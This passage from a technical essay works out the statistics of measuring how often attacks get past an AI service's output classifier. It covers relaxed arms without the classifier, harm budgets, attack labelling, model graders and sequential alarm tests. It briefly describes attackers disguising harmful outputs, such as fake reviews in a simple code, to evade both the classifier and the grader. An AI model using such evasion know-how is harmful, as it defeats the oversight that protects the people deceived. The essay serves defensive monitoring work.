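Suppose each attacker makes 20 attempts in a fortnight, and the outcomes of the same attacker's attempts have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure). At an average success rate of 40%, individual attackers' rates would then typically differ from the average by about 27 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the standard error grows by a factor of √6.7, or about 2.6. The signal in the 1% arm falls from 4.2 standard errors to 1.6, and an operator using the 1.96 threshold would miss the doubling more than half the time.

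The table gives the results for several shares and includes a second change, in which the relaxed success rate rises from 40% to 60%. For that change, the operator should test the relaxed rate on its own, because the ratio b would add the random variation in the production rate and wouldn't move if both rates rose by the same factor. The last column gives the number of attacks that succeed only because the classifier is off, before either change.

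| Share in relaxed arm | Attackers in the arm | b doubles, independent attempts | b doubles, 20 attempts per attacker | Relaxed rate rises from 40% to 60%, 20 attempts per attacker | Extra successes per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 53 |
| 2% | 14 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 106 |
| 5% | 35 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 266 |
| 10% | 70 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 532 |
| 50% | 350 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 8.9 | 2,660 |

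(The three middle columns are in standard errors.)

To detect the doubling of b four times out of five, the operator needs to put about 6% of accounts in the relaxed arm, which adds about 320 successful attacks per fortnight. The service would have had 280 without a relaxed arm, so this measurement would more than double the harm.

For b, a 50% share is worse than 10%. Successes are rare in production, so production needs many more attempts than the relaxed arm. The best share for detecting a doubling of b is about 17%, and even that gives only 3.1 standard errors. Xu and colleagues call 50% the "maximum power ramp" for ordinary product tests because the variance of a simple comparison is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share that gets the new version. That assumes outcomes vary equally in both groups, which they don't here.

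With the same clustering and 1% of traffic in the relaxed arm, a doubling of production's success rate would be a change of about 3.7 standard errors in production data alone. Finding out whether the classifier is responsible for the increase takes far more data.

### The number of separate attackers sets the limit

Collecting more attempts from each attacker can only partly make up for a small arm. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) showed in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* that when the number of groups (here, attackers) is fixed, precision approaches a ceiling as the groups grow. The ceiling depends only on how many groups there are and how alike their members are. In the running example, unlimited attempts from each attacker would raise the signal at 1% only from 1.6 to 1.7 standard errors. Twice as many attackers making 20 attempts each would raise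 it to 2.3.

Their check for whether a trial can work at all is to multiply the number of people each arm would need if they were independent by ρ. The number of groups per arm must be larger than the result. In their example, a health authority had 20 midwifery teams per arm and wanted to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. If the mothers were independent, the trial would have needed 385 per arm. With ρ at 0.005, the product is about 2, so the trial is feasible. With ρ at 0.07, the product is 27, which exceeds the number of teams, so no number of mothers per team would be enough. The smallest rise the trial could then detect was about 12 percentage points, which required 3,780 mothers per arm.

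The same check works for comparing two fortnights of one relaxed arm. To detect a rise in the relaxed rate from 40% to 60% four times out of five, the operator needs about 95 independent attempts in each fortnight. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 28.5, so the arm has to contain at least 29 attackers. A 1% arm has only 7 attackers, so it can't detect the rise that reliably, however often they try.

The result depends heavily on ρ, and 0.3 is high by medical standards. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* cites one analysis of 1,039 correlations from primary care with an overall value of 0.01, and another of 145 correlations with a median of 0.045 and a maximum of 0.28. If ρ were 0.045, a 1% arm would detect the doubling of b at 3.1 standard errors. But ρ seems likely to be much higher for attackers, because all of an attacker's attempts come from the same person,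 often with the same script, while patients at one clinic have little in common apart from the clinic. Hidden replay can estimate ρ before anyone gets the weaker service, at least for attacks that take one reply.

Attackers also differ greatly in how often they try, which increases the design effect. If m̄ is the average number of attempts and cv is the standard deviation of that number divided by its average, the design effect is roughly 1 + ((cv² + 1)m̄ − 1)ρ. With an average of 20 attempts and a cv of 1, it is 12.7 instead of 6.7, and the signal for a doubling of b falls to 1.2 standard errors at a 1% share of traffic and 2.0 at 5%.

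Many people will try only once, which lowers the design effect. Lange, Kasza and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials*, derive design effects for trials that mix single and grouped observations, such as studies of newborns that include twins and triplets. They warn that ignoring the grouping can make a trial too small or too large. In the running example, if half the attempts came from people who tried once and half from people who tried 20 times, the overall design effect would be the average of 1 and 6.7, or 3.85. The 1% arm would then detect the doubling at about 2.2 standard errors.

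Assigning linked accounts together protects against attackers who keep retrying, but it also reduces the number of attackers in the arm. Suppose each of the 700 attackers spreads 20 attempts evenly over five accounts. If the operator assigned each account separately, a 1% arm would contain four attempts from each of about 35 attackers, instead of 20 from each of 7. The signal would rise from 1.6 to about 2.5 standard errors, but each attacker would be almost five times as likely to reach the arm. For fake reviews, I would still keep linked accounts together and accept the weaker signal.

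Even these calculations are optimistic with only seven attackers, because the normal approximation needs larger samples. Altman and Bland add that the two estimates must come from different individuals, but some attackers will be active in both fortnights. This overlap usually makes the formula overstate the error, because an unusually skilled attacker in the arm raises both estimates. The operator can bootstrap instead, as Manapat suggested for Stripe's estimates. His version repeatedly draws payments at random from the existing records, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time to see how much it varies. Here the operator should draw attackers, each with all their attempts from both fortnights, because drawing single attempts would again treat the attempts as independent.

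### Setting the harm budget

The last column of the table gives averages, but a limit on harm also has to allow for fortnights with more attackers than average. Suppose the operator will accept at most a 5% chance of causing more than 100 extra successes in a fortnight. A 1% arm contains 7 attackers on average and causes 53 extra successes. About one fortnight in twenty, it contains 12 or more attackers, and 12 would cause about 91 extra successes. The largest acceptable share is therefore only slightly above 1%, although the average alone would suggest nearly 2%.

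*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) applies this kind of limit in an algorithm for releasing new software in stages. The company sets a total budget for harm and a maximum probability of exceeding it. Before each stage, the algorithm uses the results so far to estimate how much of the budget remains. It then picks the largest group that keeps the probability of exceeding the budget below that stage's limit, or releases to no one if no group qualifies. A maximum probability of 5% spread evenly over five stages allows about 1% per stage.

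An operator can use the same rule to find the largest share it may serve, but should serve the smallest share that still detects the change. The main version of the algorithm treats users' outcomes as independent, so it would set the group too large if attackers are clustered. The algorithm also has to estimate the added harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the treated users under the normal defences. The output classifier's recorded flags in the relaxed arm largely supply this missing information.

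In the example, the budget allows about 1% and the measurement needs 6%, so no share works within a fortnight. If the operator can wait longer and new attackers keep arriving at the same rate, a 1% arm would reach 2.8 standard errors with about six weeks of data on each side of the change, and each fortnight would stay within budget. But the operator doesn't know when the change will come, so the arm has to be running beforehand. Over a year, a 1% arm would add about 1,400 successful attacks and a 5% arm about 6,900, even if attackers never adapted.

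The budget has to be set before the sample size. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) suggests setting a cost budget for a software release by multiplying the smallest effect worth detecting by the number of users needed to detect it. This guarantees enough data, and it makes sense when a company is risking its own sales. In a relaxed arm, however, it would mean accepting 320 extra fake reviews a fortnight to get enough data, even though the people misled by those reviews have no stake in the experiment being large enough.

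Xu and colleagues measure the risk of a release as the size of its effect, times the proportion of users it can affect, times the share of traffic that gets it. They set a minimum for the last two factors, because they consider a very bad change too risky even for a few users. An AI operator should do the same, because cutting the share of traffic with weaker defences from 1% to 0.1% makes a catastrophic answer less likely but doesn't make it acceptable.

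Other parts of LinkedIn's method are a poor fit for a relaxed arm. Its algorithm allows up to a 20% chance of wrongly judging a release safe enough to expand, because the company can identify bad experiments quickly. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, the algorithm recommends expanding anyway. A relaxed arm should instead shut down if the evidence is still unclear at the end of its planned run.

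An arm too small to detect anything can do more harm than a larger one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that cuts revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of traffic for two weeks would lose more money than testing it on 50% for two days, and only the shorter test would detect the loss. They also found that most long-term holdouts, in which a small group of users goes without a new feature for a month or more, end without anyone learning anything. They advise running one only for a clear purpose.

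### Alternatives to a fixed share

One alternative is to use a larger share for a shorter time. Xu and colleagues found that 10% of traffic for one week gave much more precise results than 5% for two weeks, because most users in the second week had already visited in the first. When they asked LinkedIn staff which option was more likely to give a significant result, most chose two weeks.

The same can happen with attackers. Suppose they each make ten attempts a week and don't leave. Two weeks at 5% would yield 700 attempts from 35 attackers, and a one-week burst at 10% would yield the same number from 70 attackers. Both would cause 266 extra successes, but a rise in the relaxed rate from 40% to 60% would be 3.8 standard errors in the burst, compared with 2.8 over the two weeks. But the burst would give twice as many attackers a chance to discover the arm, and the operator would learn nothing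 between bursts. If most attackers are new each week, the burst loses its advantage.

These comparisons assume that the operator analyses the data once, on a date fixed beforehand. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, note that such a test misses small faults if run too early and lets large ones do damage if run too late. Tests designed for repeated checking can end a burst sooner when the change is large.

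The operator could also vary the share with a risk score, as Stripe did, giving fewer of the riskiest accounts the weaker service. This reduces the worst harm but makes the estimate of the overall success rate considerably less precise. If half of the attempts come from accounts with a 9% chance of assignment and half from accounts with a 1% chance, the arm receives 5% of all attempts. But each attempt in the second group has nine times the weight of one in the first, so the estimate is only as precise as one from a uniform 1.8% arm. Raising the share for risky accounts would improve precision, as Manapat noted for Stripe's payments, but would also increase the harm.

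Using a larger share is easier to justify if it covers only mild harms. For example, the operator might relax the classifier for 5% of accounts, but only when they ask for fake reviews. However, if only 300 of the 1,000 daily attempts are for fake reviews, this arm gets 15 attempts a day, the same as a 1.5% arm covering everything. The results also apply only to fake reviews, and an attacker who wants help with a serious crime may use tricks that nobody bothers to use for a review.

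Finally, the operator can pool several categories of harm. It shouldn't simply add up the attempts if the categories have different shares. Take two categories with 500 attempts each and a true bypass ratio of 0.05 in both:

| Category | Share in relaxed arm | Relaxed successes | Production successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 10% | 30 of 50 (60%) | 13.5 of 450 (3%) |
| Spam | 1% | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4.95 of 495 (1%) |
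| Simple total | | 31 of 55 (56%) | 18.45 of 945 (2%) |

The simple totals give a ratio of 0.035, which is too low because fake reviews, where attacks succeed more often, make up most of the relaxed arm but less than half of production. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which Deeks and Higgins set out for combining medical studies, gives the correct 0.05 because it compares the arms within each category before combining the results.

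Pooling the categories works well if a new trick defeats the classifier in all of them. With five equal categories and different attackers in each, pooling shrinks the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. If the trick works in only one category and doubles the ratio there, the pooled ratio rises only from 0.05 to 0.06. The signal in ln b is almost four times smaller than in that category alone, which outweighs the smaller standard error, so pooling makes detection harder. Pooling also adds little if the same attackers are active in all five categories, because the data still come from the same few people.

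### Services with few attacks

If a service receives 50 attack attempts a day instead of 1,000, and they come from 35 attackers over a fortnight, a 1% arm would contain no attackers in 70% of fortnights. A 5% arm would contain fewer than two on average, and a doubling of b would equal 0.6 standard errors. Even the best share, 17%, would raise that only to 0.7. To reach 2.8 standard errors with 5% of accounts, the operator would need about ten months of data before the change and ten months after it, with new attackers arriving throughout.

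With so few attempts, production may also have no successes, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The usual remedy, which Deeks and Higgins describe, is to add 0.5 to the counts of successes and failures in each arm. If 3 of 7 attempts succeed in the relaxed arm and none of 693 in production, the bypass ratio is then about 0.0016. A single success in production would double it. When neither arm has a success, the ratio is undefined even with the correction.

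A small service is therefore better off with hidden replay. If attacks on it need only a single reply, the operator can run the attempts of all 35 attackers through the weaker stack without giving any attacker an extra answer. This would detect a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60% at 2.8 standard errors. A 5% relaxed arm would need a service twenty times as large to detect the same rise equally well.

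## Labelling attack attempts and successes

The sample sizes above assume that the operator can count attack attempts and successes correctly. Both counts depend on judgement, because somebody has to pick the attempts out from ordinary requests and then decide which ones gave the attacker something harmful. Mistakes at either step can shift the bypass ratio as much as a real change in the attacks.

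### Counting attempts

Counting attempts from the log of what the defences flagged gives badly wrong results if the log comes from the layer under test. Suppose the operator counts a request as an attempt whenever the output classifier flags the reply. In production, the classifier blocks every reply it flags, so none of the counted attempts succeeds. In the relaxed arm, the system releases the flagged replies, so nearly all the counted attempts succeed. The bypass ratio is then zero, and it stays at zero when attackers learn to pass the classifier, because an attack that passes is not counted as an attempt.

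The operator therefore needs a separate detector, with the same version and threshold in both arms. It should share as little as possible with the layer under test, because classifiers trained on the same examples tend to miss the same disguises. For example, if the detector catches 95% of the attempts that the output classifier can stop or that fail anyway, but only half of those that can pass the classifier, then for every 1,000 attempts in each arm it would find 10 of the 20 successes in production and 371 of the 400 in the relaxed arm. The measured ratio of production successes to relaxed-arm successes would be 0.027 instead of 0.05.

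The detector also has to read the same part of each conversation in both arms. An attacker in production may rewrite a blocked request three times, making it more suspicious each time, while an attacker in the relaxed arm accepts the fake review and leaves. A detector that reads whole conversations would catch the production attacker more often. It should read only the user's messages up to the first reply that the output classifier flags, because both arms treat the user identically until then. The operator can still read the rest of the conversation to see whether the attempt succeeds.

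Staff should check a random sample of the traffic that the detector doesn't flag, though this sets only a loose limit on how many attacks it misses. Suppose the service handles a million conversations a day, the detector finds 1,000 attacks, and staff read 2,000 unflagged conversations without finding another. They can be 95% confident only that the detector misses fewer than about 1,500 attacks a day, so it could still miss more than it finds. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with rare model failures. When the researchers used their labels on direct sampling, most of the failure types they were looking for never appeared.

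Staff will find more attacks if they read more of the conversations that a second detector rates as slightly suspicious. To correct the estimate for this uneven sampling, they can then weight each conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection, as Stripe did with payments. Very large weights would make the estimate as erratic as Stripe's.

### What counts as a success

Tests of jailbreaks often count any reply other than a refusal as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this can be misleading, because a model could score badly by answering harmless prompts. They examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a well-known study and found that many were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy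 in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two.

A model can also comply with an attacker's request without giving useful help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier work which found that many alleged jailbreaks produced invented or practically useless instructions.

The operator should define success by what the attacker obtains. For fake reviews, a reply might count as a success if it contains a review of a product the user hasn't tried and somebody could post that review with minor edits or none. A template full of blanks wouldn't count, and neither would an essay on how fake reviews work. A customer who wants help wording a complaint about their own kettle isn't making an attack attempt.

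The rule also has to set the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but gave the new attack 392 tries at each prompt and the older one a single try. When the researchers sent each unaltered prompt to a small Meta model 50 times, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. Attackers in production retry after a block, so the operator should compare the arms over the same number of requests, such as the first ten in each conversation.

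Some outcomes, such as disputed card payments, take time to appear. If a fake review counts as a success only after it is posted on a shop's website, the latest attempts will look like failures because too few days have passed. The operator should wait the same length of time after every attempt before recording its result.

### How far to trust a model as grader

Reading 1,000 replies a day would take two or three people, so an operator will probably have a model do most of the grading. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four such graders with about 6,600 human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many of the graders did little better than guessing. One grader scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one with a probability between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. In one comparison, an attack that tries many small variations of a prompt looked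 the strongest, but it was the weakest after a correction for false positives.

These results come from a deliberately difficult sample. People labelled only replies that another grader had called harmful, which left out the plain refusals that make up much of real traffic. They also labelled a reply as harmful if the model was willing to help, even if the help would not have worked. The graders would presumably do better on all of an operator's traffic, but the success rate in production depends on the small number of replies that look like successes, which are the kind this study tested.

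Using more graders may not help much. For some types of request, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

A grader may also make different mistakes on different systems. Let q be its sensitivity (the share of real successes that it recognises) and f its false-positive rate (the share of failures that it calls successes). If the true success rate is s, the grader reports on average

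p = q × s + f × (1 − s).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two imaginary systems whose true success rate is 0.5. The grader is right 80% of the time on both, but reports 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

### What a good grader does to the bypass ratio

Take a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate in both arms. In the running example, it reports

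- production: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0278
- relaxed arm: 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.366

so the bypass ratio appears as 0.0278 / 0.366 = 0.076 instead of 0.05. About a third of production's apparent successes are really failures, compared with less than 2% in the relaxed arm.

The error also makes a real change look smaller. If production's true rate doubles to 0.04, the apparent ratio rises from 0.076 to 0.125, a factor of 1.6 rather than 2. The ratio would also rise to 0.125 if the attacks stayed the same but the grader's false-positive rate went from 1% to 3%, perhaps because of an update. The operator should therefore keep the grader's version and instructions fixed, and give it the same set of human-labelled replies every week to see whether its answers change.

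Rogan and Gladen published a correction for such errors in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. Collecting the terms in s gives p = f + (q − f) × s, and therefore

s = (p − f) / (q − f).

For production, this gives (0.0278 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.02, and for the relaxed arm (0.366 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.40. When the operator divides one by the other, q − f cancels:

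b = (p_P − f) / (p_R − f) = 0.0178 / 0.356 = 0.05.

The ratio therefore doesn't depend on the sensitivity, provided the sensitivity is the same in both arms, but it does depend on the false-positive rate.

### Why the false-positive rate matters most

The operator has to estimate f from replies that people have labelled. Suppose people confirm 500 failures and the grader calls 5 of them successes. The best estimate of f is 1%, but anything from about 0.4% to 2.3% is plausible. The corrected ratio is 0.066 at the lower end of that range and 0.014 at the upper end.

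Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, which in the notation used here is

variance of s ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + s² q(1 − q)/m₁] / (q − f)².

Here n is the number of attempts that the machine grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-confirmed failures and successes used to measure its errors. The false-positive term is multiplied by (1 − s)², which is 0.96 in production, and the sensitivity term by s², which is 0.0004. With 13,860 attempts from a fortnight and 500 confirmed cases of each kind, uncertainty about f accounts for 90% of the variance and uncertainty about q for less than 1%. The standard error is 0.5 percentage points on a rate of 2%.

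The operator should check about eleven failures for every success, according to the rule Lee and colleagues derive for dividing up human labels. In the relaxed arm, nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 140 attempts, so knowing more about the grader would barely reduce it.

The correction can also produce negative rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates fell below zero when the researchers had only three labels for estimating false positives. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the corrected rate to zero in such cases. Doing the same for the production rate would make the bypass ratio zero and the classifier look perfect, so an operator should give an upper limit instead.

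*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer transactions that found only about a fifth of the defects. In one batch, it flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects. If a grader reports no attack successes, no correction can recover the ones it missed.

### Combining machine and human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) calculates the success rate from the machine's labels for all attempts, then subtracts the machine's average error on a random sample that people have also labelled. If the machine labels 2.78% of all attempts as successes, and in a sample of 1,000 it labels 28 as successes where people label 20, the estimate is 2.78% − 0.8%, or about 2%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the machine's labels less weight when they are less informative. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give formulas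 for the variance of both methods and show that they are more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

The first four rows of the table apply standard formulas to the 13,860 attempts in production over a fortnight, with 1,000 human labels. The last row also uses 1,000 labels, but people check all of the roughly 385 apparent successes and use the other 615 labels on a random sample of apparent failures.

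| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.41 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.37 |
| PPI++ | 0.30 |
| Checking every apparent success | 0.21 |

(All five figures assume independent attempts, and the last is rough because the 615 apparent failures would contain only one or two missed successes.)

Checking every apparent success seems best for most operators. It removes false positives, which distort the measured success rate most when success is rare. The remaining rates are 0.018 in production and 0.36 in the relaxed arm, which give the correct ratio of 0.05. People can also label all 140 attempts in the relaxed arm, but production's rate would then need to include an estimate of the successes that the grader missed.

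Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if the true success rate differs between the labelled sample and the traffic being measured, so using old human labels can give a wrong estimate. Suppose the true rate in production rises to 10% and the machine's labels give 9.9%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract last month's error of 0.8 points and give 9.1%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction would give 10%. An operator who expects the rate to change should therefore either label a fresh sample each period or use Rogan-Gladen.

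Rogan-Gladen can also fail, because it assumes that the grader's error rates are the same everywhere. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested graders on two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one grader's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. Correcting both models' scores with the grader's error rates on one model's answers can make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. The two arms run the same model, so the grader's error rates should differ less between them, but they may still differ because production's successes include only attacks that got past the classifier. The operator should measure the grader's errors separately in each arm.

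Human labels contain errors too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 of its hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. A 5% disagreement rate would be acceptable for the relaxed arm, but it is more than twice production's success rate. Two people should label each apparent success independently, and a third should settle disagreements.

### Hiding the arm from the graders

A grader who knows that a reply comes from the relaxed arm may label it harmful because they expect harm. Removing the arm's name isn't enough, because a refusal from the output classifier shows that the reply came from production. The operator can instead give graders the reply that the model originally wrote, whether or not the user received it. The operator then uses the log to check whether a harmful reply reached the user and so counts as a success. This works for single replies, but a long conversation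 in production contains the attacker's reactions to being blocked, which are hard to disguise.

People also shouldn't see the machine's verdict before they give their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which biases people towards agreeing with it. Staff who check apparent successes should therefore get them mixed with apparent failures, so that they can't infer the verdict from being asked to check a case.

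Missing grades need their own label. Leong found that when three reasoning models were limited to 16 tokens (pieces of words) of output, none gave a valid score in 100 attempts, and software could read the empty answer as a default score. One of the models needed about two and a half times as many tokens for harmful prompts with an attack attached as for simple harmless ones. If the software treats an empty answer as "no harm", the operator will lose track of attacks more often than of ordinary requests.

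### Attackers who fool the grader as well

An attacker who disguises a fake review, for instance by asking for it to be written in a simple code, may get it past both the output classifier and the grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a test in which some attacks made graders label every harmful output as safe.

Suppose that, of every 1,000 attempts, 80 that the classifier used to stop now get past it with such a disguise, and the grader detects only 5% of them. Production's true success rate rises from 2% to 10%, but the measured rate rises only from 2.8% to 3.1%. In the relaxed arm, the true rate stays at 40% while the measured rate falls from 37% to 30%. The true bypass ratio rises to 0.25, but the operator measures 0.10.

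Correcting with last month's error rates won't fix this, because the grader's sensitivity has since dropped by different amounts in the two arms. Checking apparent successes won't either, because the disguised reviews aren't among them. Staff who read every attempt in the relaxed arm would have a good chance of noticing the disguise, since about 11 of the 140 attempts in a fortnight would use it. A grader built on a different model from the classifier may also resist a disguise designed for the classifier. Once staff know how the disguise works, they can decode the replies before grading them.

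## Statistical signals of a real shift

An operator that grades attacks every day will want to compare each day's results with earlier ones. If it tests each day against a fixed baseline at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks with no real shift is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

Repeatedly testing all the data so far, instead of testing each day separately, still produces too many false alarms. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 experiments in which both arms drew from the same distribution, and tested at the 5% level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. The standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gave false alarms in 64 experiments, and the standard Mann-Whitney test in 57. A sequential test, whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often anyone checks, gave none. With the standard tests, checking daily would cause fewer false alarms than checking after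 every observation, but the chance of one still grows with each check.

### Netflix's canary tests

Lindon and colleagues developed their test because Netflix engineers repeatedly ran one-look tests on release canaries, hoping to catch faults early. The researchers also wanted to compare more than averages. For example, Netflix measures how long a title takes to start after a viewer presses play. A new version might leave the average unchanged but make a few viewers, probably those with slow connections, wait much longer. Attack results can change in the same way. If graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for usefulness to the attacker, the average could stay level while a few answers become far more dangerous.

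The test therefore compares whole distributions. For each arm, it estimates the share of observations at or below every possible value, and puts a band around that curve. After n observations, the band extends above and below the curve by

ε = 0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n],

where e is about 2.718 and α is the permitted chance that the true curve ever falls outside the band. With 140 observations and α = 0.025, ε is 23 percentage points. A band that is valid for only one look would need 12.5 points, so the freedom to check at any time nearly doubles the width.

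The test raises an alarm as soon as the two arms' bands separate at any value. If the arms are identical, the bands may overlap forever, so the developer also sets a tolerance, and the test stops without an alarm once the bands rule out any larger difference. The developer can calculate in advance the maximum number of observations this could take.

Lindon and colleagues describe two real faults that their test detected with a 1% limit on false alarms. In one, a new version of the app made titles slower to start, and the test detected the delay after about 65 seconds. By 100 seconds, the confidence bands showed that the median wait had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the other, a bug stopped playback on multiple devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's existing method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

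A relaxed arm with 10 attempts a day falls far short of this. If the share of answers above some usefulness score rose from 40% to 60%, the bands for the periods before and after the change would separate only with about 790 attempts in each period, which would take 79 days before the change and 79 days after. In production, even two weeks of data (13,860 attempts) leaves a band of ±2.4 points, so the test would miss a rise in the success rate from 2% to 4%.

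The stopping rule is also less useful here. Engineers can ship a release and stop testing once they have shown that it makes no meaningful difference, but attackers may adapt the day after the operator has shown that nothing has changed.

### Counting successes and checking the split

Lindon and colleagues test the times between events such as successful starts, which assumes that the events occur at a steady rate. That assumption is reasonable for a test lasting a few seconds. The relaxed arm has only about four successes a day, so a test there would take much longer, and the rate may change during it because attackers may be busier at weekends.

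Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, get around this by looking only at which arm each success comes from. If a busy weekend raises both arms' rates by the same factor, the chance that the next success comes from production doesn't change. With 99% of attempts in production and 1% in the relaxed arm, that chance is

0.99 s_P / (0.99 s_P + 0.01 s_R) = 0.99 b / (0.99 b + 0.01).

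In the running example, b is 0.05 and production supplies 83.2% of successes. If b doubles to 0.10, production supplies 90.8%.

The test measures how much better a range of other shares fits the observed counts than the share under test does. It rejects the tested share when this ratio, called a Bayes factor, reaches 20, which keeps the chance of ever rejecting a correct share to at most 5%. At a streaming company, this method took less than a second to detect a bug affecting about 60% of devices. *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* describes a related method that also gives a band for each arm's cumulative rate of events, so an operator could follow production and the relaxed arm separately on the same chart.

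One advantage of the formula is that operators don't have to count failed attempts, which are easy to miss. But it assumes that attempts still split 99 to 1, which stops being true if attackers find the relaxed arm and move there.

The same test can check the split between the arms. Lindon and Malek recommend doing this throughout an experiment, because an unexpected ratio often reveals a fault in how the software assigns people or cleans the data. They cite one experiment in which the software removed people from one arm depending on their results. An operator should check accounts and attack attempts separately. A wrong split of accounts suggests a software fault. If the accounts split correctly but the attempts don't, attackers may have found the relaxed arm. For example, if that arm starts receiving 20 attempts a day instead of 10 while production still receives 990, the test would typically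 detect the change within about two days, provided the attempts are independent.

### Testing for a change, not a difference

Because the two arms are supposed to differ, Lindon and Malek's test would reject the hypothesis of equal success rates within the first day. To detect a change since the baseline period, the test has to use a bypass ratio of 0.05 instead of 1 as its null hypothesis. Their method allows this because any given ratio corresponds to a share of successes.

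The operator only has an estimate of the baseline. After a fortnight, if attempts are independent, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.040 to 0.063. Lindon and Malek prove that their test will eventually reject any value that isn't exactly right. This is normally desirable, but here it means that a baseline of 0.05 will eventually cause an alarm if the true ratio has been 0.055 all along. It is safer to test whether b has risen above a limit that would matter, such as 0.075.

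Another approach needs no baseline. The operator can calculate a range for b each day with an any-time method, and keep only the values that every day's range has included. Some values should remain if b is constant, so if none do, b has very probably changed. Lindon and Malek saw this when comparing two versions of a sign-up page. No constant pair of success rates fitted the data, but a constant ratio between the two rates did, and the test could pick the better version in about one week instead of nine.

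Lindon and Malek's test also takes longer to detect a shift that begins later. If b doubles on the day the test begins, detection takes about 250 successes, or six days. If b doubles after 60 quiet days, detection takes about 20 days because the old successes dilute the new ones. The operator doesn't know when attackers will adapt, so it needs a test that gives less weight to the quiet period.

### The CUSUM test, step by step

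A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, does this by never letting its running total fall below zero. The operator first picks a change worth detecting, such as a rise in the production success rate from 0.02 to 0.04. Each result then changes the total by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at the new rate than at the old one:

- A success adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693.
- A failure subtracts 0.0206, because ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206.

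If the total would go below zero, the operator sets it to zero. If it reaches a chosen threshold h, the operator treats this as an alarm.

For a rise from 0.40 to 0.60 in the relaxed arm, each success adds 0.405 to the total and each failure subtracts 0.405, but the total never falls below 0. If the first five results are failure, success, success, failure, success, the total goes 0, 0.41, 0.81, 0.41, 0.81.

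While the production rate stays at 0.02, the steps average −0.00634 and the total keeps returning to zero. After a rise to 0.04, they average +0.00793 and it climbs. Write μ₀ for the size of the average fall before the change and μ₁ for the average rise after it. Wald's approximation, named after the statistician who developed sequential testing in the 1940s, then gives

attempts until a true alarm ≈ (h + e^(−h) − 1) / μ₁

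attempts between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / μ₀.

A higher threshold lengthens the delay roughly in proportion, but makes false alarms exponentially rarer. The approximation assumes that the total lands exactly on the threshold, but the last success usually pushes it past, so the delay and the time between false alarms are both somewhat longer. The table gives the results with and without a correction for this overshoot, for 990 attempts a day in production and 10 in the relaxed arm.

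| | Production, 0.02 to 0.04 | Relaxed arm, 0.40 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 8 | 5 |
| Delay, Wald's approximation | about 880 attempts (0.9 days) | 49 attempts (4.9 days) |
| Delay, allowing for overshoot | about 915 attempts (0.9 days) | 55 attempts (5.5 days) |
| Time between false alarms, Wald's approximation | about 470 days | 176 days |
| Time between false alarms, allowing for overshoot | about 590 days | 284 days |

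The relaxed arm has the larger correction because its steps are bigger. A threshold of 5 is 12.3 steps high, so an alarm requires a climb of 13 steps.

The delays apply only to the change the operator chose. If production's success rate rose to 0.03 instead of 0.04, the same CUSUM would take three or four days to signal. A grader update that produces more false positives could also trigger it.

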